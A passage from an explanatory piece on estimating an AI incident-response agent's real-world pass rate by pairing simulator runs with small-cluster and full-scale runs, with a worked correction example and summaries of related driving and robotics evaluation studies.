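The first stage should eliminate weak agents and expose obvious exploits. The second stage is cheap enough to repeat often. At the prices used earlier, a 3.3-hour incident on 16 GPUs costs about $140 to $190, so 100 such incidents would cost about $14,000 to $19,000. If the simulated and real results disagree too much, Zhao and colleagues suggest first adding simulated runs, in case the disagreement is due to chance, and then improving the simulator. If neither works, the developer should report the smallest difference that the data can rule out.

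Someone other than the agent's developers should pick the paired incidents. In the MetaFine protocol, the benchmark's operators draw all the test cases at random and specify which ones a laboratory must run on hardware, so the laboratory can't choose cases that suit its robot. A company could give the same job to the team that runs its cluster.

The small cluster can also make the large-scale runs go further. Let S be the result on the small cluster and L the result at full scale. The same reasoning as before gives

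E[L] = E[f] + E[S − f] + E[L − S]

Suppose the agent passes 80% of 1,000 simulated incidents. Engineers run 100 other incidents both in the simulator and on the small cluster. The agent passes 16 only in the simulator and 4 only on the small cluster, so the correction is −12 points. They run 20 more on the small cluster and at full scale, and the agent passes 2 only on the small cluster, so the second correction is −10 points. The estimated pass rate at full scale is 58%, with a standard error of about 8 points. This is only slightly better than the 9 points from 20 direct pairs in the first version of the worked example, but the company also learns where the agent's performance drops. The method works only for incidents that engineers can reproduce at both cluster sizes. Luo and colleagues did something similar with two driving simulators, using runs on a cheaper one to reduce the number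 they needed on a more expensive one from 715 to 350.

The 20 large-scale runs that go into the average have to be a random sample. The company should report the additional runs of scale-only faults separately, because including them would make those faults look far more common than they are. Researchers are also studying how to choose each real trial based on earlier results. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this within a budget of 100 robot trials.

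A new generation of the agent needs new pairs, but the old ones are still of some use. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) trained a model on results from five earlier versions of a driving system, with 1,000 scenes for each. They then used its predictions to help evaluate a sixth version with only 200 scenes of its own. The estimate's variance was 38.4% lower than that of a plain average over those 200 scenes. This test was run entirely in simulation, with the more realistic kind of run standing in for real driving. The method still needs results from the new version to correct the predictions' errors.

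Once an agent is deployed, each incident it handles can supply another pair if engineers reproduce the incident in the simulator. These pairs come from the real distribution and take little extra work. Operators will sometimes take over when the agent seems about to do damage, and those incidents should count as failures. Leaving them out would inflate the agent's score in the situations where operators trusted it least.
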